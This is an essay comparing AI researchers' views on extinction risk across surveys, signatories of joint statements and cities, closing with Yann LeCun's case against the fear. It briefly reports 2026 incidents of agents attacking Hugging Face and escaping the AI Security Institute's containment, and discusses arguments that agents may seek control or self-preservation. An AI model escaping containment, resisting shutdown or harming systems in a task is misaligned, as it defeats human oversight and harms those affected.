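A larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to contradict the AI Impacts figures. It collected 4,260 usable responses in June and July 2024. The team, based at University College London, invited nearly 100,000 people who had written recent AI papers on a preprint site. The questionnaire was in English only, respondents were not paid, and the response rate was 7.6 per cent. Of those who named the country where they worked, a quarter were in the United States, 11 per cent in Britain and 8 per cent in China.

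Respondents wrote their own answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 per cent of the answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

Suppose a researcher believes that there is a 5 per cent chance of AI eventually causing extinction, and that AI is already flooding elections with false stories. She will say 5 per cent if asked for the probability of extinction, but may well say misinformation if asked what worries her most. Both answers are honest, and a journalist could count her either among the many experts who see a real risk of extinction or among the 97 per cent who have other priorities.

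Another difference between the two questions is that the AI Impacts survey named extinction, so respondents had to consider it, whereas the London survey counted only what came to mind unprompted. Estimates of small probabilities are especially easy to influence. Grace and her co-authors cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on how the question was worded, and were much lower when the question included example odds of unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so the wording may sway them less.

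The figure for existential risk also depends on how answers were categorized. The London team counted "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent) separately, but some of those answers would fall under existential risk as defined here, which includes a permanent loss of control. The three categories together come to at most 8.4 per cent, close to the 8.8 per cent for misinformation.

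A 5 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so a researcher who took her own figure literally would struggle to explain why something else worried her more. She may care less about distant events, or she may say "5 per cent" to mean that she can't rule extinction out. Answers change easily with the wording of the question, which favours the second explanation.

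O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. That is fair, since being good at building AI does not make someone good at forecasting. But they also conclude that researchers mostly see AI as "normal technology", and a question about a single top worry is not enough to support that. In the same survey, 51 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. Those who agreed were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5 per cent against 1 per cent), and more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Expecting powerful AI seems to raise both fear and enthusiasm, and it may do the same among researchers educated in Asia.

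The London team also checked whether researchers in Britain differed from other respondents on any major issue. It found no substantial differences but published no figures. Roughly 400 respondents worked in Britain, and at the overall rate about 14 of them would have named existential risk, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

A survey of students in Beijing shows that the same people can seem more or less worried about AI depending on the question. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students in April 2024, about half from Tsinghua and half from Peking University. Asked to rank possible causes of human extinction, the students put misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Asked which risks of AI concerned them most, they gave existential risk the second-highest number of first-choice votes. Only 17 per cent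 worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64 per cent did not. These last figures may be consistent with the Asian median of 10 per cent, since somebody who puts the chance at one in ten could easily say that she isn't worried.

### Whom researchers trust

In the 2019 survey, researchers from different regions differed more clearly in trust than in fear. Zhang and colleagues asked how much people trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Researchers with first degrees from China gave the Chinese government an average of 1.30, while those with first degrees from the United States gave it 0.14. The two groups rated the American government almost the same, at 1.00 and 1.08. Chinese-educated researchers also trusted technology companies more, including Western ones. Each of these averages is based on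 fewer than 30 people, but the gap in trust in the Chinese government is too large to be due to sampling error.

The differences over safety were smaller. On another scale from 0 to 3, respondents rated how important it was to make AI "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". The average was 2.51 for Asia, 2.23 for Europe and 2.18 for North America, with 36 to 55 answers from each. This is consistent with the later AI Impacts result, though this question's wording covers ordinary reliability as well as loss of control. Overall, 68 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority, and neither place of study nor place of work had a statistically significant effect on that opinion. However, the estimates for place of work were too imprecise to rule out a fairly large effect.

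People's support for regulation depends partly on whether they trust whoever would enforce it. Among the Beijing students, 85 per cent wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI and 6 per cent did not, although 80 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm. Fewer wanted a six-month pause on large systems, with 35 per cent in support and 43 per cent opposed. Corvino and Li compare this with American polls from 2023, in which between 51 and 61 per cent of adults supported a pause.

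The students had to give their WeChat IDs to collect a small payment, so some may have chosen safe answers, such as support for regulation, which the government would like to hear. But they also ranked surveillance or loss of privacy as the most concerning risk of AI, which is a less safe answer. In 2019, Chinese-educated researchers had given preventing surveillance the lowest score of 13 issues but rated data privacy much higher, so the students may have been thinking more of companies that collect their data than of street cameras.

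Researchers worldwide are divided about how fast AI should progress. In the AI Impacts survey, 35 per cent said they would be most optimistic if progress over the next five years were slower, 38 per cent if it were faster and 27 per cent if it continued at its current pace. Only 5 per cent chose "much slower" and 16 per cent "much faster", which puts Krueger's moratorium and Andreessen's acceleration well outside the middle of the range.

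### Companies and universities

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found that views divided more by employer than by region. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 people about AI that could do the work of AI researchers and so speed up its own improvement. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 called this automation one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

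Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to such systems, while more of the academics saw major obstacles. Everyone at a frontier company described regular conversations about self-improving AI, which their leaders encouraged. But a doctoral student said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". What researchers feel comfortable discussing is part of their research culture, and here it seems to change when they change jobs.

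The interviewees offered several explanations. Company researchers have watched models overcome one supposed limit after another. Academics remember decades of broken promises, and their profession rewards criticism. Believers tend to leave universities for the companies, so the two groups differ in opinion even before workplace culture influences them. Sceptics added that companies have an incentive to impress investors.

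The study describes this as a schism between Silicon Valley and academia, which contrasts a place with a type of employer. The participants included people from Berkeley and Stanford, near OpenAI and Anthropic. If those academics were as sceptical as academics elsewhere, region would explain little of the split, but the interviews are anonymous, so nobody outside the project can check. Ten of the 25 participants joined through personal contacts and recommendations, some of them from a safety research programme in Berkeley, which may have raised the level of concern.

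Larger surveys do not show the same division. In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 per cent among both university and industry researchers. In the London survey, company researchers were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. But "industry" in those surveys covers every kind of firm, most of which do not train frontier models. The interviews also concerned a different question, whether AI will soon improve itself, and a person can expect that without expecting extinction.

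A few interviewees commented on other countries. A professor from China said that people there doubted there would be an intelligence explosion and that Chinese companies just wanted to make money from AI. Others described similar doubts in Germany and Britain. Field and colleagues call these comparisons speculative, and the remarks about China predate the official warnings of 2026.

Participants disagreed about red lines such as the ban on AI self-improvement that Yao, Hinton and Bengio had signed. One former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Critics thought a line precise enough to enforce would miss the real danger. Almost everyone preferred measures that would let outsiders see what companies are doing.

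### Tools and agents

To find the beliefs behind the disagreement, the same lead author had earlier surveyed 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers, about a tenth of those he invited (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their answers formed two clusters.

People in the first cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch off any that misbehaved, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People in the second cluster saw AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. Safety researchers rated the statement about switching AI off 1.29 on average, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry.

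Sutton, Edmonton's best-known researcher, fits neither cluster. He expects agents with goals, as the second group does, but thinks people should welcome them. The clusters describe beliefs that usually, but not always, go together.

Field suggests that sceptics may not know the arguments. Sixty-three per cent of his respondents had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Hinton's argument about subgoals, and those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion, and the causation could also run the other way, since worried people read about safety. Reading a short article, such as one by Stuart Russell, hardly changed respondents' views, though it should have changed them more if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism.

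Specialists in existential risk give much higher estimates than ordinary researchers. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit of the field's leaders gave a median probability of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The middle half of their answers ran from 14 to 50 per cent, and nobody answered below 5 per cent, the typical answer in the AI Impacts survey. These specialists may know more about the subject, but people also choose this work because they already think the danger is great, and the organisers chose whom to invite.

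Some of the 59 respondents disagreed about what they were estimating. One excluded from the estimate a future in which people deliberately empower a successor that keeps many human values. None of these studies reports a direct question about succession, so they cannot show whether few researchers hold Sutton's or Page's view or whether those who hold it rarely say so.

### No figures for cities

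None of the surveys of researchers sorts its published answers by city or institute.

| Study | Answers | How it sorts people by place |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | Country or region of first degree, and of work |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | Region of first degree |
| Corvino and Li, 2024 | 1,028 students | University |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 | A check on Britain, without figures |
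| Field, published 2025 | 111 | Not at all |
| Field and colleagues, 2025 | 25 interviews | Not at all |
| Summit poll, 2026 | 59 | Not at all |

These surveys therefore cannot show whether Toronto's researchers are more worried than Edmonton's, or whether Montreal's agree with Bengio. They also can't be used to compare Canadian and American views on extinction, because North America is a single category. Claims about attitudes in each city still depend on public statements, which come disproportionately from well-known researchers.

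The only comparison of two institutions comes from the students, with those at Tsinghua less likely than those at Peking University to think that AI will one day be more intelligent than humans. The campuses are neighbours, so location can hardly explain the difference. Corvino and Li point out that Tsinghua is more scientific and that its students reported knowing more about AI.

Comparing cities by survey would be difficult because the samples would be small. Suppose that 41 per cent of researchers in one city and 51 per cent in another put the risk at 10 per cent or more, a gap as wide as the one between the AI Impacts wordings. A pollster would need nearly 400 answers from each city to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap. At a response rate of 15 per cent, a survey would get about 150 answers from Mila, which has a little over 1,000 researchers, and five from the University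 of Alberta's 35 core AI faculty.

Even a complete count would not show whether a city shapes researchers' views or attracts people who already hold them. A student who fears AI may go to Montreal because Bengio is there, and one who wants to build agents may choose Edmonton because of Sutton. Separating the two effects would require surveying the same people before they arrived and again some years later.

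## Who signed the joint statements

Joint statements fill one gap in the surveys because signers give their names and usually their employers, so anyone can count how many came from Edmonton or Beijing. Five prominent statements on the dangers of AI appeared between March 2023 and November 2026, but their demands differed so much that signing one can't be treated as support for another.

### What each text asks for

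| Text | Request | Who would have to act | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | AI companies, or governments if companies delay | 31,810 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make reducing the risk of extinction a global priority | Nobody in particular | About 690 |
| Red lines call, 2025 | Agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do | Governments | More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations |
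| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | Not stated | 134,015 |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Test models externally "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents | The signers | Six countries and ten companies |

Of the joint statements, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked for the most immediate sacrifice. Its signers wanted a public halt that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the halt, companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules. The letter gave several reasons to sign, including propaganda and lost jobs. It also asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually "replace us".

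The 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, from the San Francisco non-profit Center for AI Safety, places extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no measures and names nobody to take them. The Center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took these risks seriously, so that each expert would know about the others. A researcher who had kept quiet for fear of sounding odd could then see that hundreds of colleagues agreed.

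Niki Iliadis, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Mark Nitzberg organised the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which sets a deadline and asks for robust enforcement but does not specify the red lines. The organisers give examples, such as mass surveillance and AI control of nuclear weapons, but endorse none of them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* sounds the strictest of the five. It calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in", but it defines neither condition. Two prominent signers described it in opposite ways in the same press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that experts "want to ban" superintelligence, while Stuart Russell said the proposal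 is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

Tegmark also said that 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. The institute's poll had found that 5 per cent supported the existing state of unregulated development, which is a different question. The 64 per cent who wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable would suit his purpose better.

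Governments and companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Paris Call came seven weeks before the deadline in the red lines call, but it contains no common limits on risk.

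### Vague requests and wide support

Dario Amodei saw little sense in the pause proposed in a 2023 open letter, but two months later he signed the extinction statement. So did Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, along with executives from Microsoft and Google, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Signing did not require any of them to change their plans. Goudarzi (2023) asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* why companies would release and keep improving a technology they feared so gravely. The statement could attract those companies' leaders partly because it did not raise that question.

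Leaving out a list of specific red lines probably helped the 2025 red lines call in China too. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 listed five red lines, and 24 people signed. The 2025 call, which has no list, has the support of the Beijing Academy of AI, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Zhipu under its international name, Z.ai. The numbers of signatories are not comparable, since the 24 came from a closed meeting. But a Chinese organisation that signed a firm ban on mass surveillance might seem to criticise its own government, so it can more easily sign a text that mentions surveillance only as an example.

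The superintelligence statement drew broad support even though it calls for a prohibition, which fits poorly with the idea that vague requests attract the widest support. Its signers include Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Prince Harry. Hinton and Bengio also signed, and Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* adds Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

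The undefined conditions must have helped, because people who want a permanent ban and people who want better testing can both accept them. The request would also require nothing of most signers, which probably mattered more. The signers the institute publicised do not include the head of any frontier company. A demanding text can therefore win very wide support from people who would not have to obey it, while the people who would have to obey it prefer a vaguer one.

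Governments also seem more willing to express concern than to agree to act. In 2023, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mostly expressed concern. Six signed the Paris Call, which called for slightly more action. American policy had also changed by then, so the difference in wording probably doesn't fully explain the drop in signers.

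### Signers by institution

The signatories of the extinction statement and the red lines call can be compared by institution, because the organisers list an affiliation beside nearly every name. For the two texts with tens of thousands of signatures, the only evidence is the names that organisers and newspapers publicised.

The table below counts each person once at every institution they currently list, including those where they hold honorary or advisory posts, but not at former employers. Roger Grosse, for example, listed both the University of Toronto and Anthropic, so he counts for both. The 2023 figures come from the roughly 690 names that the Center for AI Safety displays, and are minimums because its page can show more. The 2025 figures combine the names on the main page of the Global Call for AI Red Lines with those in its *Individual Signatories*.

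| Institution | Extinction statement, 2023 | Red lines call, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| University of Alberta and Amii | 0 | 2 |
| Mila and Université de Montréal | 4 | 5 |
| University of Toronto and Vector | 16 | 4 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 10 | 8 |
| Stanford | 12 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 30 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 64 | 18 |
| University College London | 3 | 1 |
| Oxford | 18 | 10 |
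| Cambridge | 8 | 6 |
| Tsinghua | 2 | 5 |
| Peking University | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 1 | 0 |

Toronto supplied other signers besides Hinton. The Center for AI Safety classed 11 of the 16 Toronto signers as AI scientists, compared with eight from Berkeley and Stanford together. However, ten of the 16 appear within eleven consecutive names on the list. The Center may have arranged some names itself, but the grouping suggests that colleagues passed the request to one another. If so, Toronto's total partly reflects how well someone recruited signers there.

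Montreal had only four signers in 2023, although Bengio was campaigning on the subject. One was Valérie Pisano, Mila's chief executive, whose signature is better evidence of the institute's attitude than the total is. The Vector Institute in Toronto was more reserved. Four signers listed it as an affiliation, but four weeks before the statement appeared, the Vector Institute (2023) had said that to ignore the risks of AI "or to pause all AI research is unhelpful". The pause letter had not proposed pausing all research. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) had already explained that the letter applied only to training models larger than GPT-4.

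Nobody from Edmonton appears among the names on the extinction statement. That fits Sutton's reputation, but it is weak evidence about his colleagues. Suppose that one AI professor in twenty signed such a statement, each deciding independently. The chance that none of the University of Alberta's 35 core AI faculty would sign is

0.95³⁵ ≈ 0.17,

or about one in six. Since professors also hear about statements from each other, a whole department could easily be missing for want of one enthusiast.

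Two people from Edmonton signed the red lines call. They are Randy Goebel, a principal investigator at Amii, and the university's director of research security. Reinforcement learning is better represented on these lists than Edmonton. Sutton's co-author Andrew Barto signed both texts, and David Silver signed the extinction statement.

Signing rates would give a fairer comparison than totals, but they require staff numbers counted in the same way. Mila had four signers out of more than 1,000 researchers, a rate below 0.4 per cent, but this cannot be compared with Alberta's zero out of 35 because Mila's total includes students. DeepMind's 64 signers cannot all be counted as Londoners, because Google had just merged the company with its Californian AI group.

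Changes between the two columns can come from signers moving to other universities. David Krueger and Gillian Hadfield signed both statements, but Cambridge and Toronto each lost a signer because they moved. Krueger signed as a Cambridge professor in 2023 and as a Montreal professor in 2025. Hadfield was counted under Toronto the first time, but had moved to Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore by the second.

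The Beijing counts depend on which employer each person chose to list. Huang Tiejun signed the red lines call as chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI and did not mention his post at Peking University. Zeng Yi signed in 2023 for the Chinese Academy of Sciences and in 2025 for the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Peking University's zero and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' fall from one to zero are therefore not evidence of either man's opinions. Tsinghua's rise from two to five is more informative, because Yao, Xue Lan and Liang Zheng, a vice dean of the university's institute for international AI governance, joined the list.

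OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind account for 109 of the roughly 690 names on the extinction statement, about one in six. Some critics suspected that the statement served these companies' interests. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thought that "AI bros" were pointing at a monster to distract people from data theft and pollution of the information ecosystem. Amir Hajian of the Toronto company Arteria AI told Brownell that big companies seemed to want a "moat", since strict safety rules would eliminate competitors with less money. Most signers had no such advantage to protect, but the chief executives who signed did, and newspapers gave them much of the attention.

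### How organisers found signers

Ramón Brena, the retired researcher in Mexico who received Tegmark's invitation, had already signed the pause letter. The organisers of that letter invited him to sign a different organisation's extinction statement. Tegmark wrote in the email that it was essential to "mainstream and legitimize debate about AI's most severe risks".

Brena declined, telling Brownell that the idea of AI wiping out humanity was "anthropomorphic" and had little basis in science. He also thought the comparison with pandemics was manipulative so soon after Covid-19. He had signed the pause letter because he worried about lost jobs and about companies taking people's data without consent, so wanting a pause doesn't necessarily mean fearing extinction.

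Brownell also found that the two organisations shared a donor, Open Philanthropy, which Brena had not known. She described the statements as part of a coordinated, well-funded effort to persuade politicians and the public. Anthony Aguirre, the director of the Future of Life Institute, replied that the institute had contacted people in its network because the statement reflected a shared goal of reducing the risks of an "out-of-control, unchecked race". Bengio said that signing and promoting such letters was essential to protect society from immediate and potential threats, and that he was not affiliated with either organisation.

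Aguirre's reply confirms that invitations went out through a network, though Aguirre gives a different reason for them. A shared donor may help explain why two organisations worked together, but it does not show that the signers were insincere. Brena's refusal suggests that people did read what they were asked to sign.

Bengio personally asked Sutton to sign the pause letter, and Sutton's answer, according to Brownell, was a resounding no. Sutton guessed that nobody had asked him to sign the extinction statement because his position was clear by then. He called the statements a deliberate attempt to shift the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can express without seeming extreme. He was right about the purpose, which Tegmark stated fairly openly in his email and the Center in its introduction. But Sutton does something similar when he tells audiences to welcome AI successors,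 and neither campaign is dishonest.

His case shows why a list of signers cannot measure how much of a field agrees. Organisers have little reason to invite people who will refuse. The British professional body for computing collected more than 1,300 signatures for its letter denying that AI was an existential threat, about twice the number displayed on the extinction statement. But it could appeal to a profession it already represented, so its larger total isn't a reliable measure of agreement either.

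People who agree with a statement may also stay off the list. AltaML, the Edmonton company that Nicole Janssen co-runs, told BetaKit that it "agrees in principle" with the extinction statement, but that its members found the wording "overly alarmist and fear-mongering", so none had signed (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio warn “risk of extinction from AI”*). Someone who saw only the list would have grouped AltaML with Sutton.

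Employers may also influence who signs. The Decoder noted in 2023 that Meta and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, were missing from the extinction statement. LeCun has said publicly that such fears are exaggerated, which would explain his absence. Two Meta employees signed anyway. According to Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs*, engineers at DeepMind had signed the pause letter even though it called for companies like theirs to stop work.

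Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the extinction statement, but none of them signed the red lines call, and the number of signers from their three companies fell from 109 to 33. Employees presumably find it easier to sign when their chief executive has, so some may have held back for that reason. Others may have disliked the call for binding international rules or never received an invitation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the call even though Altman did not.

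## How far paradigm, funding and politics explain the differences

Lists of signers show where people are concerned about AI, but not why. The table below lists each city's background alongside the positions of its best-known figures, including some who dissent.

| City | Founding paradigm | Funding | Politics | Existential risk | Regulation | Succession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | Neural networks | CIFAR, Ottawa, Ontario, companies | Fear of losing talent to the United States | Hinton fears it, Cohere's founders much less | Hinton wants tests before release | Hinton hopes for a superintelligence that cares for us |
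| Montreal | Neural networks that estimate probabilities | CIFAR, Quebec, Ottawa, later donors | Public consultation on ethics | Bengio and Krueger fear it, Luccioni stresses present harms | Bengio wants guardrails, Krueger a moratorium | Bengio opposes it |
| Edmonton | Reinforcement learning and games | Alberta, Ottawa, for a time Google | Hope for new industries | Sutton rejects the fear, his colleagues say little | Sutton opposes compulsory safety rules | Sutton welcomes it, White wants AI to support people |
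| Bay Area | Scale | Investors, technology companies, effective altruists | State bills and election spending | Every view from near-certain doom to dismissal | Every view from a worldwide halt to almost no rules | Some expect a handover, others campaign against it |
| London | Reinforcement learning with neural networks | Google, donors, the British state | Ambition to lead on safety, then on growth | Legg, Hassabis and Bostrom take it seriously, many computing professionals do not | Ministers rely on voluntary testing | Hassabis asks questions |
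| Beijing | No single method | State plans, companies | AI must stay "controllable" | Yao and Zeng warn of it, as officials now do | Binding rules on content, guidelines on loss of control | Xi wants a tool, Zeng symbiosis, Huang a merger |

Region and funding can't fully explain the differences, because people in the Bay Area share a location and a pool of investors but hold nearly every view in the table, including opposing ones. Region looks more important in the first three rows. Researchers in Toronto and Montreal have similar histories and issue similar warnings, while those in Edmonton differ in both method and conclusion.

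### National politics

Politics does not explain the differences within Canada. Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton have the same federal government and the same federal research chairs, yet Hinton and Bengio want regulation that Sutton regards as central control. Provincial politics explains little, since Quebec and Alberta both funded AI in the hope of new industries. People under very different governments can also share a fear, as when Yao in Beijing and Bengio in Montreal signed the same statement on red lines for AI.

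Politics does more to explain which remedies people propose. Krueger can demand that every government, including his own, halt frontier AI. Nobody prominent in Beijing does this. The most worried scientists there ask for safety spending and agreed limits while development continues. British ministers hesitate to legislate because they value early access to American models. Jasanoff's national pictures of the future therefore seem to shape views on regulation much more than views on existential risk.

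### One method, several conclusions

Sutton, Silver, Legg and Stuart Russell have all worked on agents that learn from reward, and all four know that such an agent pursues whatever its reward specifies. Legg concluded that a very capable agent of this kind could be extremely dangerous. Russell wants the machine to be unsure what people value, so that it lets people stop it. Silver hopes that an agent can adjust its own goals when it notices distress. Sutton thinks people should let many agents pursue many goals.

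Silver has also put money behind Sutton's technical forecast. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver's London company, valued at US$5 billion, is trying to reach superintelligence with the methods of DeepMind's game-playing programs. One of its new co-founders came from Flying Fish, the venture firm that works closely with Amii. Edmonton's technical ideas have evidently spread beyond Edmonton, but it is unclear whether its ideas about succession have too, because Silver has published so little on the subject.

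Even coauthors can end up on opposite sides of the debate over AI risk. In 2000 Russell and Andrew Ng published an influential method for working out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Russell became one of the main academic advocates of AI safety, while Ng dismissed the fear of killer robots. Their method may have led both to ask who sets the goals, but it didn't determine how worried they were.

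### LeCun's case against the fear

The founders of deep learning are divided in the same way. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. He had spent a year with Hinton in Toronto after his doctorate, worked with Bengio at Bell Labs in New Jersey, and belonged to the CIFAR programme that Hinton directed. Few people have shared a research culture more closely, yet LeCun told Fortune in the autumn of 2026 that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

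LeCun's oldest argument, made in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), is that AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct and no resulting urge to dominate. He told TIME in 2024 that the smartest people seldom want to be anyone's boss, and that orangutans, which live mostly alone, have no drive to dominate because it would be useless to them. His interviewer replied that this was why humans, not orangutans, were the dominant species.

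LeCun is right that intelligence and ambition are different things. This weakens Sutton's claim that power will flow to the most intelligent. It weakens Hinton's argument much less, because the agent Hinton describes seeks control to help with its task, whether or not it enjoys being in control.

LeCun also thinks that language models are a dead end. In June 2023 he explained why in a video talk to BAAI's conference in Beijing, of which the Chinese technology site PingWest published a transcript. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still right is

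(1 − e)ⁿ.

If a language model gets 1 token in 100 wrong, a 500-token answer would be right less than 1 per cent of the time. LeCun predicted that within five years "nobody in their right mind" would use such models.

That forecast has held up poorly so far, although it runs until 2028. The formula assumes that a model can't notice a mistake and go back to fix it, but today's agents often do. LeCun told a United Nations meeting in 2026 that AI built on language models had become a platform many people rely on, and that it could invent new things in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the results. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) gives the text of the speech. LeCun still denied that human-level AI would arrive in the next two or three years.

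LeCun's better argument is that the models lack sensory experience. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun told TIME that some 20 megabytes a second reach the child through the optic nerve. The total is roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, about fifty times as much as the text used to train a large model. He thinks most human knowledge comes from this experience and never gets written down. The comparison is between quantities of data rather than useful information, and much of what an eye sees is repetition. But it helps explain why a program that can pass law exams still can't clear a table.

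In place of language models, LeCun proposes what he calls objective-driven AI. The machine has a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions. It imagines a sequence of actions, predicts the result, and keeps changing the sequence to lower a total cost. In simplified form, it chooses actions a to minimise

task cost(a) + safety cost(a).

A household robot built to LeCun's design might predict that the quickest way to deliver tea would knock over a child. If the safety penalty for that is very high, the robot takes a slower route. Designers would fix some of these penalties permanently so that the system could not learn to ignore them. Bengio's guardrail also predicts harm before an action takes place. But Bengio wants a predictor without goals, whereas LeCun expects his machine to be obedient even though it would have goals and something like emotions.

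The robot's safety depends on how well its costs are designed and how accurate its predictions are. If the designers penalised injuring people but forgot to penalise confining them, it might lock the child in another room to keep the corridor clear. After the Beijing talk, Zhu Jun of Tsinghua raised the concern that the cost module might not work as specified. LeCun answered that aligning the costs with human values would take careful engineering but was "eminently doable", and that one mistake would not let AI take over.

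LeCun compared superintelligence to the turbojet. If someone had asked an aeronautical engineer in 1930 whether turbojets could be made safe, the engineer would not have known what a turbojet was, because nobody had invented one. Engineers later made jets so reliable that a plane with two engines can cross an ocean, and LeCun expects superintelligence to follow the same course. At a meeting in Seoul in October 2026, he went further and said that with proper safety standards, developing AI was safer than building jets, according to 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* ("Yann LeCun: AI rule over humanity is science fiction").

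An engineer in 1930 couldn't have promised that jets would be safe, either. If the lack of a design makes it too early to call superintelligence dangerous, it is also too early to say the danger would be easy to manage. Jets became reliable partly because people studied the crashes, which they couldn't do after an AI failure that ended human control.

LeCun conceded in Beijing that if superintelligence turned out to be a language model of the current kind, "of course we should be scared because those systems are not controllable". His calm therefore depends heavily on his forecast that superintelligence will come from a different technology. Hinton could accept almost everything LeCun says about today's models and still be afraid, because he expects their successors to become superintelligent.

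The incidents of 2026 have not changed LeCun's mind. He told Forlini that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and he blamed leaky, badly designed enclosures. He called such incidents "totally preventable". They may be, but the AI Security Institute, whose job is to contain agents, also lost control of them. An agent that causes harm by doing what people asked is also close to the case Hinton describes.

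If some AI turns hostile, LeCun expects better AI to defeat it, as police deal with criminals. He wants companies to publish their models, partly so that the defenders stay ahead. This works if defending is about as easy as attacking. But someone defending a hospital's computers has to find every important flaw, while an attacker needs only one.

His politics follow from the same trust in openness. While still at Meta, he warned that regulating AI research would lead to "regulatory capture", in which leading companies get rules that suit them (The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*). At the United Nations, he compared limits on access to AI with limits on the printing press, and said that a few proprietary American and Chinese systems would endanger culture and democracy everywhere else. He proposes Project Tapestry, in which countries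 would train a shared model by exchanging only its numerical settings, without handing over their data.

In November LeCun accused Amodei of having exaggerated AI's dangers for seven years in order to outlaw open models, and described the circle around him as a messianic cult. 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a Chinese report on the quarrel, notes that in 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research executive, held back the full version of its model GPT-2 as too dangerous. Researchers at Cornell later rated the credibility of the full version's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a smaller version. The alarm about GPT-2 looks excessive, but a false alarm about a program that wrote fake news is weak evidence about agents that hack. In the 2023 Senate testimony LeCun was attacking, Amodei also pointed out that a company can cut off a user of a model it controls but can't recall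 a model it has released, and that point doesn't depend on his motives.

LeCun said in May 2026 that people shouldn't listen to CEOs, because they have a financial interest in making their products seem powerful (Capacity's *'Don't listen to CEOs'* (2026)). He has a financial interest too, because his company, AMI Labs, is a bet against language models. He was raising US$1 billion for it that June, according to Constantin's *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (2026).

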